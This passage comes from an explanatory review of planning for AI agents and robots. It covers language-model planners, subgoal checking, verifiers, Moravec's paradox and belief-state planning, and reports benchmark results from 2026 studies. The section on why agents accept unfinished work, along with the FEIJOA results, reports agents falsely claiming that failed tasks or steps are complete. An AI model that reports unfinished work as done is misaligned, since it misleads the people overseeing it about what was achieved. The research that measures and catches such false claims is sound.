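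That proof can fail in the earlier example, where a robot loads a dishwasher with six cups and then a bowl that needs two neighbouring slots. The rule "reach a state with fewer items on the table" allows the robot to spread out the cups so that the bowl no longer fits. If the robot can't take cups out again, it is at a dead end, where the width is infinite and the guarantee doesn't hold. To prevent this, the sketch would have to require that two neighbouring slots stay free until the bowl is in.

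### Language models as planners

All these methods need a description of what each action requires and changes. A language model can propose steps without one, which makes it useful where none exists. But it can't prove that its steps will reach the goal, that they are necessary, or that the search between them is small. Four systems from 2026 add parts of the older methods back. Each study compares its system with ReAct, a widely used loop in which a model cycles through a written thought, an action and an observation.

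In *Beyond Entangled Planning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide a task into a graph of subtasks that shows which depend on which. Each subtask gets its own plan, and the model working on it sees only that subtask's history and the results it depends on. In one trip-planning example, the agent found no return flight on the required date, so it revised the flight subtask without changing the hotel search.

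They tested the system with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 120 trip-planning tasks, 100 research questions and 100 simulated science experiments. On the questions, it produced 82% less text than Plan-and-Act, an earlier method that revises one plan for the whole task. On the experiments, it produced 70% to 75% less text and scored higher with both models. It scored higher than ReAct with GPT-4o (53.2 to 50.6) but lower with DeepSeek (56.2 to 58.3).

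Almost no trip plan met every requirement. The system produced one such plan in 120 with DeepSeek and none with GPT-4o, while Plan-and-Act produced one with DeepSeek and three with GPT-4o. Flights, hotels and meals share a budget, so subtasks that each succeed separately can still exceed it together. This can't fully explain the failures, because ReAct doesn't separate the subtasks and still produced no fully valid plan.

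The graph resembles an HTN decomposition combined with a partially ordered plan. But the model predicts the dependencies, so they may be wrong, and the graph has no causal links to show when one subtask invalidates another's result. The system reviews the graph after each batch of subtasks, but this review isn't guaranteed to catch such conflicts.

**Naming the current subgoal.** *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) has a model write four subgoals before starting. At every turn, the model names the subgoal it is working on, compares it with the current situation, and then acts. SGG-ReflAct builds on ReflAct, in which the model compares the situation only with the final goal.

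With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, success on 134 simulated household tasks rose from 35.8% to 50.7%, and success on 211 science tasks rose from 25.6% to 33.6%. Showing the model the plan without asking it to name the current subgoal raised science success by only 1.9 percentage points. With GPT-4o, household success rose from 89.6% to 90.3%, which is one more task, but science success rose from 55.5% to 64.0%.

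The plans often failed where goal regression would have succeeded. For melting a substance, the model might write the subgoal "change its state to liquid", which only restates the task. Regression would have searched for an action that produces a liquid and found heating. On 18 melting and freezing tasks, the small model earned partial credit on 14 and solved none. Jung and Jung also tried searching through alternative plans, using up to 42 model calls, but for every model and benchmark this did worse than writing a single plan. The model rated the candidates itself, without testing them in the environment, so it could rate a tidy plan highest even if the plan left out heating. Telling the planner to include the necessary operation raised GPT-4o's success on these and similar tasks by up to 16.7 points.

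The fixed list puts the subgoals in order, as a serialization does, but doesn't guarantee that they are serializable or even necessary. The agent also can't add a subgoal later. Some science tasks need only two steps, and on one group of these the small model solved 66.7% with no subgoals but only 53.3% with four.

STRIPS uses one set of logical statements to describe the world for the whole plan. When one language model plans and another acts, they may represent the current state differently. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had both models fill in the same form about the current state, with entries such as where a box is. An ordinary program compares the answers. If they conflict, it pauses the task and has the models discuss the disputed entries.

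The planner and actor disagreed at least once in 85% of the failed runs analyzed. That figure alone is weak evidence that disagreement causes failure, since long runs give the models many chances to disagree. A better test was to give both models the true state. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and GPT-5.6-terra as actor, this reduced disagreement from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Discussion without the true state helped less. It raised the same pair's success from 38.6% to 54.4% on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. On 361 desktop computer tasks, its success rate was only about one percentage point higher than that of the best alternative.

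The form serves as a STRIPS state description but has no accompanying action descriptions. The models can give the same position for the box and still mispredict what pushing it will do. They can also give the same wrong position, which the comparison can't detect.

*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to goal regression. Its agent keeps a stack with the whole task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top. A language model judges whether the current subgoal serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it now. If a prerequisite is missing, the agent puts it on top of the stack and works on it first. The agent removes a subgoal when it is completed or turns out to be misguided, then returns to the one below. After two failures in a row, the model diagnoses the cause.

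In one example, the agent has to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app, and its first request fails because it isn't logged in. The agent adds "log in" to the stack, logs in, and completes the payments. ReAct kept repeating unauthorized requests and faulty login attempts until it ran out of steps.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with ReAct and then with the stack. AppWorld's tasks take place in simulated phone apps, ALFWorld's are household tasks, and ScienceWorld's are science experiments.

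| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 → 36 | 9 → 31 | 81 → 87 | 33 → 47 |
| GPT-4o | 49 → 50 | 30 → 32 | 85 → 95 | 51 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60 → 66 | 56 → 60 | 84 → 95 | 58 → 72 |

On AppWorld, the smallest model gained the most, while GPT-4o solved only six more of the 417 hard tasks. The models tested are also not the strongest of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about how much the best current agents would gain.

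On the hard AppWorld tasks, the stack roughly doubled the number of tokens (word fragments) the smallest model used per attempt, from 223,000 to 449,000. Because the model solved more tasks, it used 44% fewer tokens per solved task. On ScienceWorld, it used 71% more tokens per solved task. Both the check before acting and the diagnosis after failure matter. Without the check, the smallest model solved 76% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than with plain ReAct.

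STRIPS reads an action's preconditions from its description before the robot moves, whereas Liu and colleagues' agent has to infer them from the instructions, its experience and error messages, often after it has begun to act. Returning to an earlier subgoal changes only the plan and doesn't undo actions such as a payment to the wrong person. To prevent endless loops, the agent also can't add the same prerequisite to a given subgoal twice. If it has already added logging in as a prerequisite and a later action logs it out, it can't add that step to the stack again for the same subgoal, so the model has to recover without using the stack.

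## Why are physical tasks easier to plan than others?

Physical goals tend to split into steps whose completion someone can perceive, which makes a plan easier to form and to repair when a step fails. Someone who has never used a particular dishwasher can still list the steps for loading it and describe how each will look when finished, but few people could do this for restoring trust between two teams.

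Physical tasks tend to be easier to plan than others, though some are very hard to plan, and even a task that is easy to plan can be hard to carry out. An IKEA cupboard comes with a booklet that shows how it should look at each stage, which gives the buyer both a plan and completion criteria. Robots still can't carry out that plan. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that the closest demonstration was a robot that positioned planks while a person did all the screwing.

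### Six useful properties

Everyday physical tasks tend to have six properties that help a planner.

In a physical task, the state is visible and usually stays the same between observations. A cup in the rack will normally still be there a minute later. *TiPToP* (2026), a planning system for robot arms, depends on this because it observes the scene only once, then plans the whole sequence of movements and carries it out. The plan can fail if someone moves an object after that observation.

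In physical tasks, observers agree on whether a condition holds, often because they can measure it. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), which tests planning on simulated robots, counts a cube as having reached its target when the two are within 0.04 metres of each other. Anyone who measures the distance gets the same answer, so the agent can leave the check to a sensor or a program. A criterion that observers agree on can still be incomplete, as this one is, because it ignores which way up the cube is.

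The effects of a physical action appear soon after it. When a failure shows immediately, the planner knows which step to repeat, whereas a failure that shows ten steps later could have been caused by any of the ten. The AI researcher Jason Wei includes quick and objective results in his criteria for tasks that are easy to verify.

Physical actions mostly affect nearby objects, so subgoals seldom interfere with each other. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, and a planner might have to check all of them for conflicts. If each object affects only its two neighbours, the planner has to check only about 20 pairs.

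The preconditions of physical tasks are widely known, and many are visible. In one *TiPToP* example, a robot has to serve packets of crackers on trays, but a drink can is blocking every grasp of one packet. The robot has to move the can first, and a camera can show both that this step is necessary and that it is complete. By contrast, a mediator may not know whether a team needs an apology before it will agree to a meeting.

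Finally, the agent can undo many steps, so a mistake such as putting a cup in the wrong slot usually costs only time.

### Near-decomposability

Simon described local effects more exactly with the idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which the interactions among parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures differ at first, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take days to do so. Each room is almost independent of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only through their overall temperatures.

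A planner can therefore treat the parts of a job separately if the job ends before the slow influences between them add up. Loading a dishwasher takes minutes, so these influences rarely matter. But in a renovation that takes months, damp from fresh plaster can warp a wooden floor that another team laid correctly.

Simon extended the idea into the "empty world" hypothesis that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. In STRIPS, facts not listed in an action's effects stay unchanged, a convention that works well only where this hypothesis holds.

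Simon thought that organisations were nearly decomposable too, with departmental boundaries acting as walls. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, called the general assumption "a little optimistic". He argued that links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. This objection matters more for the trust task than for the dishwasher, because a careless remark can spread through both teams and undo weeks of work, while a misplaced cup seldom affects anything outside the rack.

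The table gives rough scores for the three running tasks.

| Property | Dishwasher | New programming language | Trust between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| State visible and lasting | Mostly; a closed door hides the cups | Mostly; files stay the same, but untested behaviour is hidden | No; feelings are private and can change overnight |
| Observers agree | Yes | Yes, where there are tests | Only about events, such as who attended |
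| Effects appear soon | Yes; seconds | Yes; minutes | No; often weeks |
| Effects local | Mostly; items compete for space | Partly; shared code can break distant modules | No |
| Preconditions known | Yes | Mostly; the compiler reports many that are missing | Partly |
| Steps reversible | Mostly; not if a cup breaks | Yes; the agent can restore an old version | Rarely |

The program scores about as well as the dishwasher, although nothing in it is physical in the ordinary sense.

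### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that reasoning tasks people find hard are fairly easy to program, while seeing, moving and grasping are hard to program. According to Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot*, he thought it "difficult or impossible" for a computer to match a one-year-old's skills at these.

Much of this still holds. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known humanoid robots could handle any stairs or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered, "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was "totally solved".

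In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its own model on everyday tasks such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, after training on less than nine hours of examples for most tasks. A comparison model without earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks.

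Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox largely to a shortage of data. People don't write down how to move an arm to clean a pan, because everyone already knows how and no one can put it into words. The order of the steps is much easier to write down, so a language model can learn a good deal about the plan from text but very little about the movements.

This makes Moravec's paradox compatible with the claim about planning. However, the paradox also covers perception, and a robot may not be able to detect that a step is complete even when any person could see it. How much a robot benefits from visible steps therefore depends on how well it sees.

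### Board games in a physics engine

In *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020) put three games into a physics simulator. One was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In the physical version, a ball-shaped robot rolls through a maze and pushes the boxes, while small pegs on the floor keep the boxes on the grid.

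The agents learned by trial and error. Similar agents can solve over 90% of the hardest levels in the ordinary game, but the basic agent solved only 9.4% in the physical version with pegs. The other games were also much harder in physical form. An agent that controlled a robot arm needed about a million games of tic-tac-toe before it played convincingly. At Go on a 7 × 7 board, it won about one game in 1,000 and showed no sign of improving.

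Mirza and colleagues thought the difficulty came from combining movement with reasoning over many moves, more than from the individual movements. The basic agent had to discover what counted as a move in the game while learning which moves to make.

They also gave Sokoban agents the location of everything on the grid and trained them with a reward for reaching a specified next position. Success rose to 54.6% when an expert program chose these positions, and to 30.2% when they were random legal positions. Learning what a completed step looks like seems to have helped even when the steps weren't chosen to solve the puzzle, though part of the gain may have come from the extra information.

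Without the pegs, the basic agent solved about half of the levels, partly because fewer mistakes were irreversible, as the robot could free a cornered box by rubbing against it. But the robot could also push boxes diagonally or several at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility.

*Beyond Tabula-Rasa* (Karkus, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) divides the same puzzle among three neural networks. The first makes a map from the robot's camera images, the second chooses the next move on the grid, and the third drives the robot. A separate network checks whether the move is complete by predicting whether the robot, and any box it was pushing, has come to rest near the centre of the right square. The second network then chooses another move.

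This system solved 78.7% of the hardest levels. It had 240 seconds per level, compared with 45 for the earlier agents, but those agents had an overhead view that it lacked. A fairer comparison is with the undivided agents that Karkus and colleagues trained on the same camera images. The best of these solved 1.5%.

The planning network also worked with a different body. Karkus and colleagues replaced the ball with a four-legged robot and trained a new network to drive it, but kept the planner. When both had the true map, the robot solved 73.7% of the levels and the ball solved 81.8%, though the robot had twice as much time.

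Planning was nevertheless the weakest part of the system. The ball solved 94.3% of the levels with expert instructions, and using the learned planner instead lowered that by 12.5 percentage points. Replacing the true map with one made from camera images lowered it by only another 3.1 points. Every step in physical Sokoban has a visible result and a clear criterion, but many pushes are irreversible and the boxes get in each other's way.

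Robots have since played such games with real pieces. *EO-1* (2025), a general robot model, includes an example in which the robot detects that its opponent is about to win at tic-tac-toe and places a piece to block the line. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Mahjong against people. It completed 109 of 122 games without help, and three ended in failures it couldn't recover from. In one, it misheard a player as declaring a win. In the other two, it misread a tile and made an illegal move. The robot was specialised for Mahjong and used a carefully measured table, so its record is weak evidence about unfamiliar settings.

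### Understanding a scene without reaching the goal

The most serious evidence against the claim comes from *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026), which tested 13 AI systems on simulated household tasks. Eight were general models that could see images and read instructions. They chose where to grasp, how far to move and when to let go, and a controller carried out the motions. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, achieved 13 of 60 goals.

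These eight models also answered questions about the scene and what had happened in it. They had made no measurable progress towards the goal in 71.8% of the episodes in which they answered every question correctly, compared with 76.3% of all episodes. Understanding the scene well therefore made little difference to the result.

Three tasks required the robot to use a mirror to work out how to rearrange objects. Across all the systems, the easy, visible step of moving the chosen object to its destination succeeded in 38 of 39 attempts, but the object also ended up in the required arrangement and stayed stable after release in only one.

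Some of the failures probably have more to do with control than planning, because choosing how far to move an arm is part of both. Others were clearly failures to respect preconditions. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol ready-made grasping skills, 30 of its 52 attempts were for objects outside the robot's reach. A robot obviously has to reach an object to pick it up, but whether a particular arm can reach a particular cup depends on the robot's body and position. Such preconditions are much less widely known than "the door must be open".

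Many of the tasks also lack some of the six properties, because objects are hidden or change while the robot is elsewhere. These missing properties can't explain all the failures, because every system scored zero on 15 of the 23 shared tasks that mainly tested rearranging objects or physical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues did not include non-physical tasks of similar length, so their results can't show which kind is easier to plan.

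Text-based simulations come closer to such a comparison because they remove movement. The agent writes that it is putting a cup on a shelf, and the program updates the state. *JoMoHa* (2026), a method for training a language model together with its harness, solved 97.0% of household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, 68.0% of database tasks and 45.8% of web-shopping tasks. This order fits the claim that physical tasks are easier to plan, but the benchmarks differ in length and scoring, and the household tasks belong to a few recurring types. Liu and colleagues' results support it less. GPT-4o with ReAct did far better on household tasks than on phone apps, but little better on simulated science experiments, which also involve physical steps, than on the ordinary phone-app tasks.

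### Software with tests

Translating a program that has a good test suite can be easier to plan than physical work. A test gives an exact result, often within seconds, and the agent can repeat it under the same conditions. A robot handling a cup may have to check its progress with a camera image that is blurred or taken from a bad angle. The software agent can also save the whole state before a risky change and restore it afterwards, but a robot can't restore a cup it has broken.

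This lets a software agent search by trying things out. The earlier example, a 12-step search with a check after every third step, had 108 sequences to try. If each takes the agent ten seconds, including the reset, the search takes at most 18 minutes. The agent could also try many sequences at once on separate copies of the program. A robot that needs 90 seconds for each sequence and another 90 to put everything back would take over five hours to try them all. It could search in a simulation instead, but the result would be only as good as the simulation's model of friction, weight and position.

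The effects of a change are less local in software than in physical tasks. Two modules far apart in the program may depend on the same code, and no wall contains the effects of changing it. A broad test suite compensates by showing which distant parts a change has broken. Without one, the agent can still read every line but may not know what the code does in unusual cases. Software's advantage for planning comes from the tests and from being able to copy the program, so it doesn't extend to deciding which features users will want.

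### Hidden physical facts

Some physical conditions are as hard to observe as trust. A bolt holds two parts together because it is under tension, but two bolts at different tensions can look identical. A torque wrench measures how hard the bolt is to turn, which also depends on friction, so the reading is only a proxy for tension. A wound can look clean while an infection develops, and the surgeon may not find out until days later.

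Other facts are hidden because the work happens in a cramped space. Rivière and Denain's tasks include connecting the cables inside a computer case, where a robot has little room and a poor view. No robot had attempted the full task when they wrote. Whether the computer starts is a good test of the goal, but if it doesn't, the test may not show which cable is loose.

People can also alter a physical setting to make planning easier. Rivière and Denain report that robots can pick items in warehouses with over 99% reliability. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task and to stable surroundings that the owner can design around the robot. In a home, people move things and buy new ones, so a robot can rely much less on what it saw or learned earlier.

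Whether a task is physical is therefore only a rough guide to whether it has the six properties. Bookkeeping has most of them, because entries stay where they are, anyone can check the totals, and a correcting entry can reverse a mistake. Writing a mathematical proof with a program that checks each line also has most of them, although a correct line may not help finish the proof. Farming and surgery are physical, but farming lacks quick results, and surgery has many steps that no one can reverse.

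Even two jobs on the same car can differ in how easy they are to plan. When a mechanic changes a wheel, nearly every step is visible, quick and reversible. The main exception is the tension in the wheel bolts, which the mechanic can't see. An intermittent electrical fault is harder because it may disappear whenever the mechanic looks for it, and the only evidence that a repair worked may be that the fault hasn't come back for several weeks.

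## How well do robots check their own steps?

Robots can tell fairly reliably whether a step succeeded when a camera can see whether an object has moved into place. They do much worse when success depends on contact between parts, or when they have to estimate how far a task has progressed. Checking steps raises task success by anywhere from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, depending partly on how often steps fail and how the robot can respond.

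### Checking before and after each action

FEIJOA, whose plan format of subgoals and completion criteria appeared earlier, directs Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Agarwal and colleagues gave it everyday instructions, such as cleaning a whiteboard or throwing soda cans into a bin.

Before the robot uses a skill such as picking or wiping, the harness tests the skill's preconditions. It samples places where the robot could stand and discards those where the robot would hit something or couldn't reach the target. If none remain, it blocks the action, and the agent can choose another object. In one test, the robot had to fetch a teddy bear when only one of three was within reach. It succeeded in all five trials with this check and in one of five without it.

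After the action, the gripper's sensor helps show whether the robot is holding something. To check a placement or a wiped board, the harness relies on the second language model described earlier, which sees the before-and-after images but not the agent's history.

FEIJOA completed 35 of 50 trials, including 17 in which it recovered from a failed action or check. It usually recovered by driving to a new position and trying again. Of the 15 failures, 13 came from the robot's physical skills and two from identifying objects or from the agent's reasoning. The table groups the trials by the number of skills each task needed, not counting driving.

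| Skills needed | Successful trials | Subgoals completed in failed trials | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13 of 16 (81%) | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 3–5 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 53% | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 or more | 10 of 16 (62%) | 72% | 8.7 minutes |

Success fell as tasks became longer, but the groups were so small that three more successes on the longest tasks would have brought them level with the shortest.

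Agarwal and colleagues tested what the judge contributes, using 20 placing and wiping steps that had failed in these trials. They restored the agent's records to the moment after each failure and had the agent choose its next action again. The agent marked the failed step as done and moved on in 9 of the 20 cases when it had only the skill's text report. It did so in 6 cases when it had before-and-after images, and in 2 when it also had the judge's verdict. The researchers think the judge succeeds because it is asked a direct question and given no other information that could bias it.

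However, they had identified the 20 failures by checking the judge's failure verdicts by hand. The judge was therefore right in all 20 cases, and the two remaining errors occurred when the agent moved on despite a correct verdict. The 20 exclude any failures that the judge missed, so the judge's miss rate is unknown.

The sample is also too small to show that the verdict helps more than the images alone. Even if the verdict corrected four decisions and spoiled none, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The fall from nine errors to two is stronger evidence that the images and verdict together help.

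### Why agents accept unfinished work

*RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed the task was complete at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

The agents often had the evidence they needed. A separate judge that saw only the last images each agent had received caught 80.9% of the false claims by Codex and 70.2% of those by Claude Code. The judge of Codex's claims ran on the same model as Codex, but with a fresh context. That model could therefore interpret most of these images correctly, but didn't while carrying out the task. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' explanation that a judge does better without the agent's history. Choosing a judge also requires knowing how many true claims it rejects, because a judge that rejected every claim would catch all the false ones.

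Checks on single actions helped less. *RUIBench* includes automatic checks, based on the robot's measurements and cameras, that agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the share of failed episodes that ended in a false claim from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but didn't raise task success. These checks can't replace a goal test, partly because a robot can successfully grasp and place the wrong cup.

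### Motion is easier to judge than contact

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automatic judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.77.

The judge models were nearly perfect when an object's visible motion showed whether a step had succeeded, but close to chance when success depended on contact. For example, a plug resting against a socket can look much like one that has clicked into place. On assembly tasks that depend heavily on contact, no model scored above 0.60. The models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous, so unclear images are likely to lead them to mark unfinished steps as complete.

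Training a judge on robot data can help a great deal with familiar robots and very little with others. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained an open model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. The trained judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from one robot model that was also in the training data. For 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Chen measured how often the judge would score a random success above a random failure. The trained judge scored 0.890, while the original model scored 0.900. Navasardyan and colleagues likewise found that models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

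A verifier that runs during a task can also fail by missing completed steps. *LADDER* (2026), a set of long simulated robot tasks, compared a visual verifier's outputs with the simulator's record over 23,145 calls. When the verifier reported that a step was done, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it recognised a finished step only 61.8% of the time. After each miss, the system keeps working on the finished step, which can use up the time it needs for later ones.

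In a system from NVIDIA, a general vision-language model checks a robot's progress about every five seconds and can interrupt the robot. *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's judgements with the simulator's record in 90 episodes. With Claude Opus 4.6, 84 of the 102 errors were in judging completion and four were in planning. Errors about completion also made up at least about two thirds of the errors for each of the other three models audited.

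These counts probably exaggerate the share of completion errors. If the model wrongly marks a subgoal as complete and the system moves on, the audit can count that mistake twice. The model also checks for completion many times per episode but plans only occasionally, so it has more chances to get completion wrong.

The models differed in which mistake they made more often. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 35 completed states and reported 22 false completions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, missed 41 and reported 136 false completions. A stricter standard for accepting a step might therefore help the small model but would probably make Claude Opus 4.6 miss more completed states.

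### Measuring progress is harder than recognising the end

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a Google DeepMind model that plans a robot's steps and tracks their progress on video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports its results on two tests. The model was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was 57.4% accurate at placing progress in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

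Google's developer guide *Video understanding* shows how the two tasks differ. In one example prompt, the model must give the time at which a task was completed, or no time if it wasn't. In the other, it must judge how much of the task is complete at the end of the video. Scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable, because random guessing among five equally common bands would be right 20% of the time, and a model that estimates 39% when the true figure is 41% chooses the wrong band.

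Estimating progress is still likely to be harder than checking completion. A completion criterion describes one state, and a single image is often enough to check it. Estimating a percentage requires a scale and a judgment of how much work remains. A robot that has loaded five of six cups is 83% finished by cup count, but if the last cup is stuck under a pan, most of the working time may still be ahead.

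Similar images can also belong to different stages of a task. An empty gripper above a cup may be about to pick it up or may have just put it down. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) therefore uses a model that combines the current image with earlier ones. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 models on estimating progress from a single observation. Their estimates were unreliable, often only coarse guesses, and sensitive to camera viewpoint.

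A robot can also lose progress, for example by dropping an object. *HELP* (2026) includes a benchmark that separately tests whether a model can recognise the final state, follow progress over the whole video, and tell whether the situation improved, stayed the same or got worse between two moments.

It may be easier to judge the direction of a change than its size. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked six models 80 yes-or-no questions about whether a subgoal was complete and 80 about whether a movement had brought it closer. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.5% of the completion questions and 76.25% of the progress questions correctly. Four of the other five models also did better on completion, by 6 to 13 percentage points. The models saw images from before and after the movement for the progress questions, but from only one moment for the completion questions.

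A robot with a list of subgoals can check whether each one is complete and count the completed ones, instead of estimating its progress as a percentage. The count shows how much of the plan the robot has carried out, which is useful only if the plan leads to the goal.

### How much does a check improve the result?

Four studies compared robot systems with and without some kind of check. They placed the check at different points:

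- In *ReflexMem* (2026), a small neural network examines camera images and decides whether the robot may move on to the next subgoal. The comparison system moves on after a fixed time, based on how long such steps usually take.
- Li and colleagues' MotorMind uses one vision-language model in several roles, including planner, monitor and verifier. The verifier judges each attempt at a subgoal after it ends.
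- Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, trained a verifier to detect when a movement is going wrong. The system then adds a recovery instruction to the robot's original one.
- Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, check plans before the robot moves. Their system predicts the result of each proposed plan and looks for one that should reach the goal.

| Study and test | Success without the check | Success with it | Episodes per version |
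|---|---|---|---|
| *ReflexMem*, simulation | 47.0% | 80.9% | 800 |
| Li and colleagues, simulation | 60.0% | 66.7% | Probably 30 or 60 |
| Song and colleagues, simulation without disturbances | 93.7% | 94.1% | 1,000 |
| Song and colleagues, simulation with combined disturbances | 70.7% | 80.2% | 1,000 |
| Song and colleagues, real robot | 82.5% | 88.3% | 120 |
| Eze and Crick, real robot | 53.3% | 83.3% | 60 |
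| Eze and Crick, simulated nut assembly | 17.0% | 58.0% | 100 |

The measured benefit of the trained check depends on what replaces it. *ReflexMem* also tested marking every subgoal as done after the robot's first short burst of movement. This succeeded in 94 of 800 episodes, compared with 376 for the timer and 647 for the trained check. The trained check therefore adds 34 percentage points over the timer, but 69 over marking subgoals as done after the first movement.

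How much checking helps also depends on how often something goes wrong. Song and colleagues compared their trained verifier with a privileged one that could read the simulator's state, including the exact positions of objects. Without disturbances, even the privileged verifier raised success by only half a percentage point, to 94.2%, because the robot rarely needed help. When disturbances moved both the object and its destination and also added noise to the robot's actions, the privileged verifier raised success to 82.6%, and the trained verifier achieved about four fifths of that gain.

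Only 61.1% of the trained verifier's warnings were correct, but waiting for four warnings in a row before intervening raised the share of correct interventions to 79.2%. An unnecessary intervention adds a few movements, and the tests without disturbances showed no sign that it made the robot fail more often. The verifier detected 94.9% of the risky moments when it was given a short sequence of images and robot measurements, compared with 75.5% when it was given only a single moment.

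A check helps most if the robot can do something useful when a step fails. Removing replanning cut MotorMind's success rate from 66.7% to 36.7%, a much larger drop than removing the verifier caused. Removing the verifier did less harm partly because other checks remained. The gripper could still show that the robot had lost its grasp, and the monitor still checked for problems during each step.

MotorMind never succeeded without its planner. Its model had no training on these tasks, and the rest of the system depends on the planner for its subgoals and criteria. Robots don't always need a separate planner, though, because three other systems that had trained on the tasks succeeded in at least 98% of the undisturbed episodes without one.

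Eze and Crick counted planning failures separately from execution failures. Without the check, GPT-4o got only about four of 60 plans wrong, and the check reduced this to zero. Corrected plans can therefore explain at most four of the 18 additional successes.

Most of the gain came from fewer failed grasps and placements. Execution failures fell from 43.3% of episodes to 16.7%, although both versions used the same physical skills and the check ran before the robot moved. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The check may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or conditions may have differed between the runs. The published percentages for GPT-4o alone add up to 103%, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.

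A separate test gives better evidence that the check can recognise good plans. On 42 real scenes, the check ranked a correct plan first 71.4% of the time from ordinary camera images, compared with about 6% for choosing at random. This rose to 97.6% when the system first converted the image into a simulated view like those in its training data. Eze and Crick note that tasks with more conflicts between steps would be a stronger test, since GPT-4o already planned most of these tasks correctly.

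### What a small sample can show

Success was 6.7 percentage points higher with MotorMind's verifier, a difference of two episodes if each version had 30 and four if each had 60. With 30 episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 31. Changing only the time limit affected success more than the verifier did: the success rate was 66.7% with limits of 300 and 450 seconds, 50.0% with 900 seconds, and 60.0% with an hour. The verifier may therefore have helped, made no difference, or done harm. Removing replanning lowered success by 30 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

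Chen and colleagues ran 42 trials of each version of their system on a real robot. The full version succeeded in 42.9% of trials, compared with 14.3% for the robot's basic control model alone, a difference large enough to detect with so few trials. But two versions that each had some of the tools removed succeeded in 45.2% and 40.5%. The confidence interval for the full version runs from 29% to 58%, so we can't tell from these trials which of the three is best.

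Song and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes per condition, enough to detect smaller effects, but only for the tasks and disturbances they simulated. The real robot succeeded seven more times in 120 trials with their verifier than without it (88.3% versus 82.5%). The confidence interval for this effect runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 15. A study would need nearly 600 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of this size.

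## What does planning cost when the state is only partly visible?

In the worst case, hidden facts make planning exponentially harder, because the planner has to prepare for every situation that fits what the agent has seen so far. Everyday tasks are often much easier, since one well-chosen observation can rule out most of the possibilities.

### Planning for several possible states

Suppose an owner asks a robot to put a red cup in the dishwasher. The cup isn't on the table, so it is either in the study or already in the dishwasher, whose door is shut. The robot's belief state contains both possibilities. The goal may already hold, but the robot knows this only if the goal holds in every possibility in its belief state.

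A planner updates a belief state in two stages. It works out where the next action could lead from each possible state, then keeps only the results that fit what the agent observes. Opening the door leaves two possible states, both with the door down, and an image of the rack rules out one of them. The plan therefore branches:

1. Open the door and look.
2. If the cup is in the rack, shut the door.
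3. If it isn't, fetch the cup from the study, put it in the rack and shut the door.

If the cup was inside all along, opening and shutting the door leaves the room exactly as it was. PLANEX dropped such pairs of actions because they have no net physical effect. Here the robot opens and shuts the door only to look inside, which reduces the belief state from two states to one.

A planner can treat "know whether the cup is inside" as a subgoal. A belief state satisfies this subgoal when the cup is inside in every remaining possible state, or outside in every one. *Planning with Incomplete Information* (Bonet and Geffner, 2000) describes a planner that searches through belief states and accepts goals about what the agent knows.

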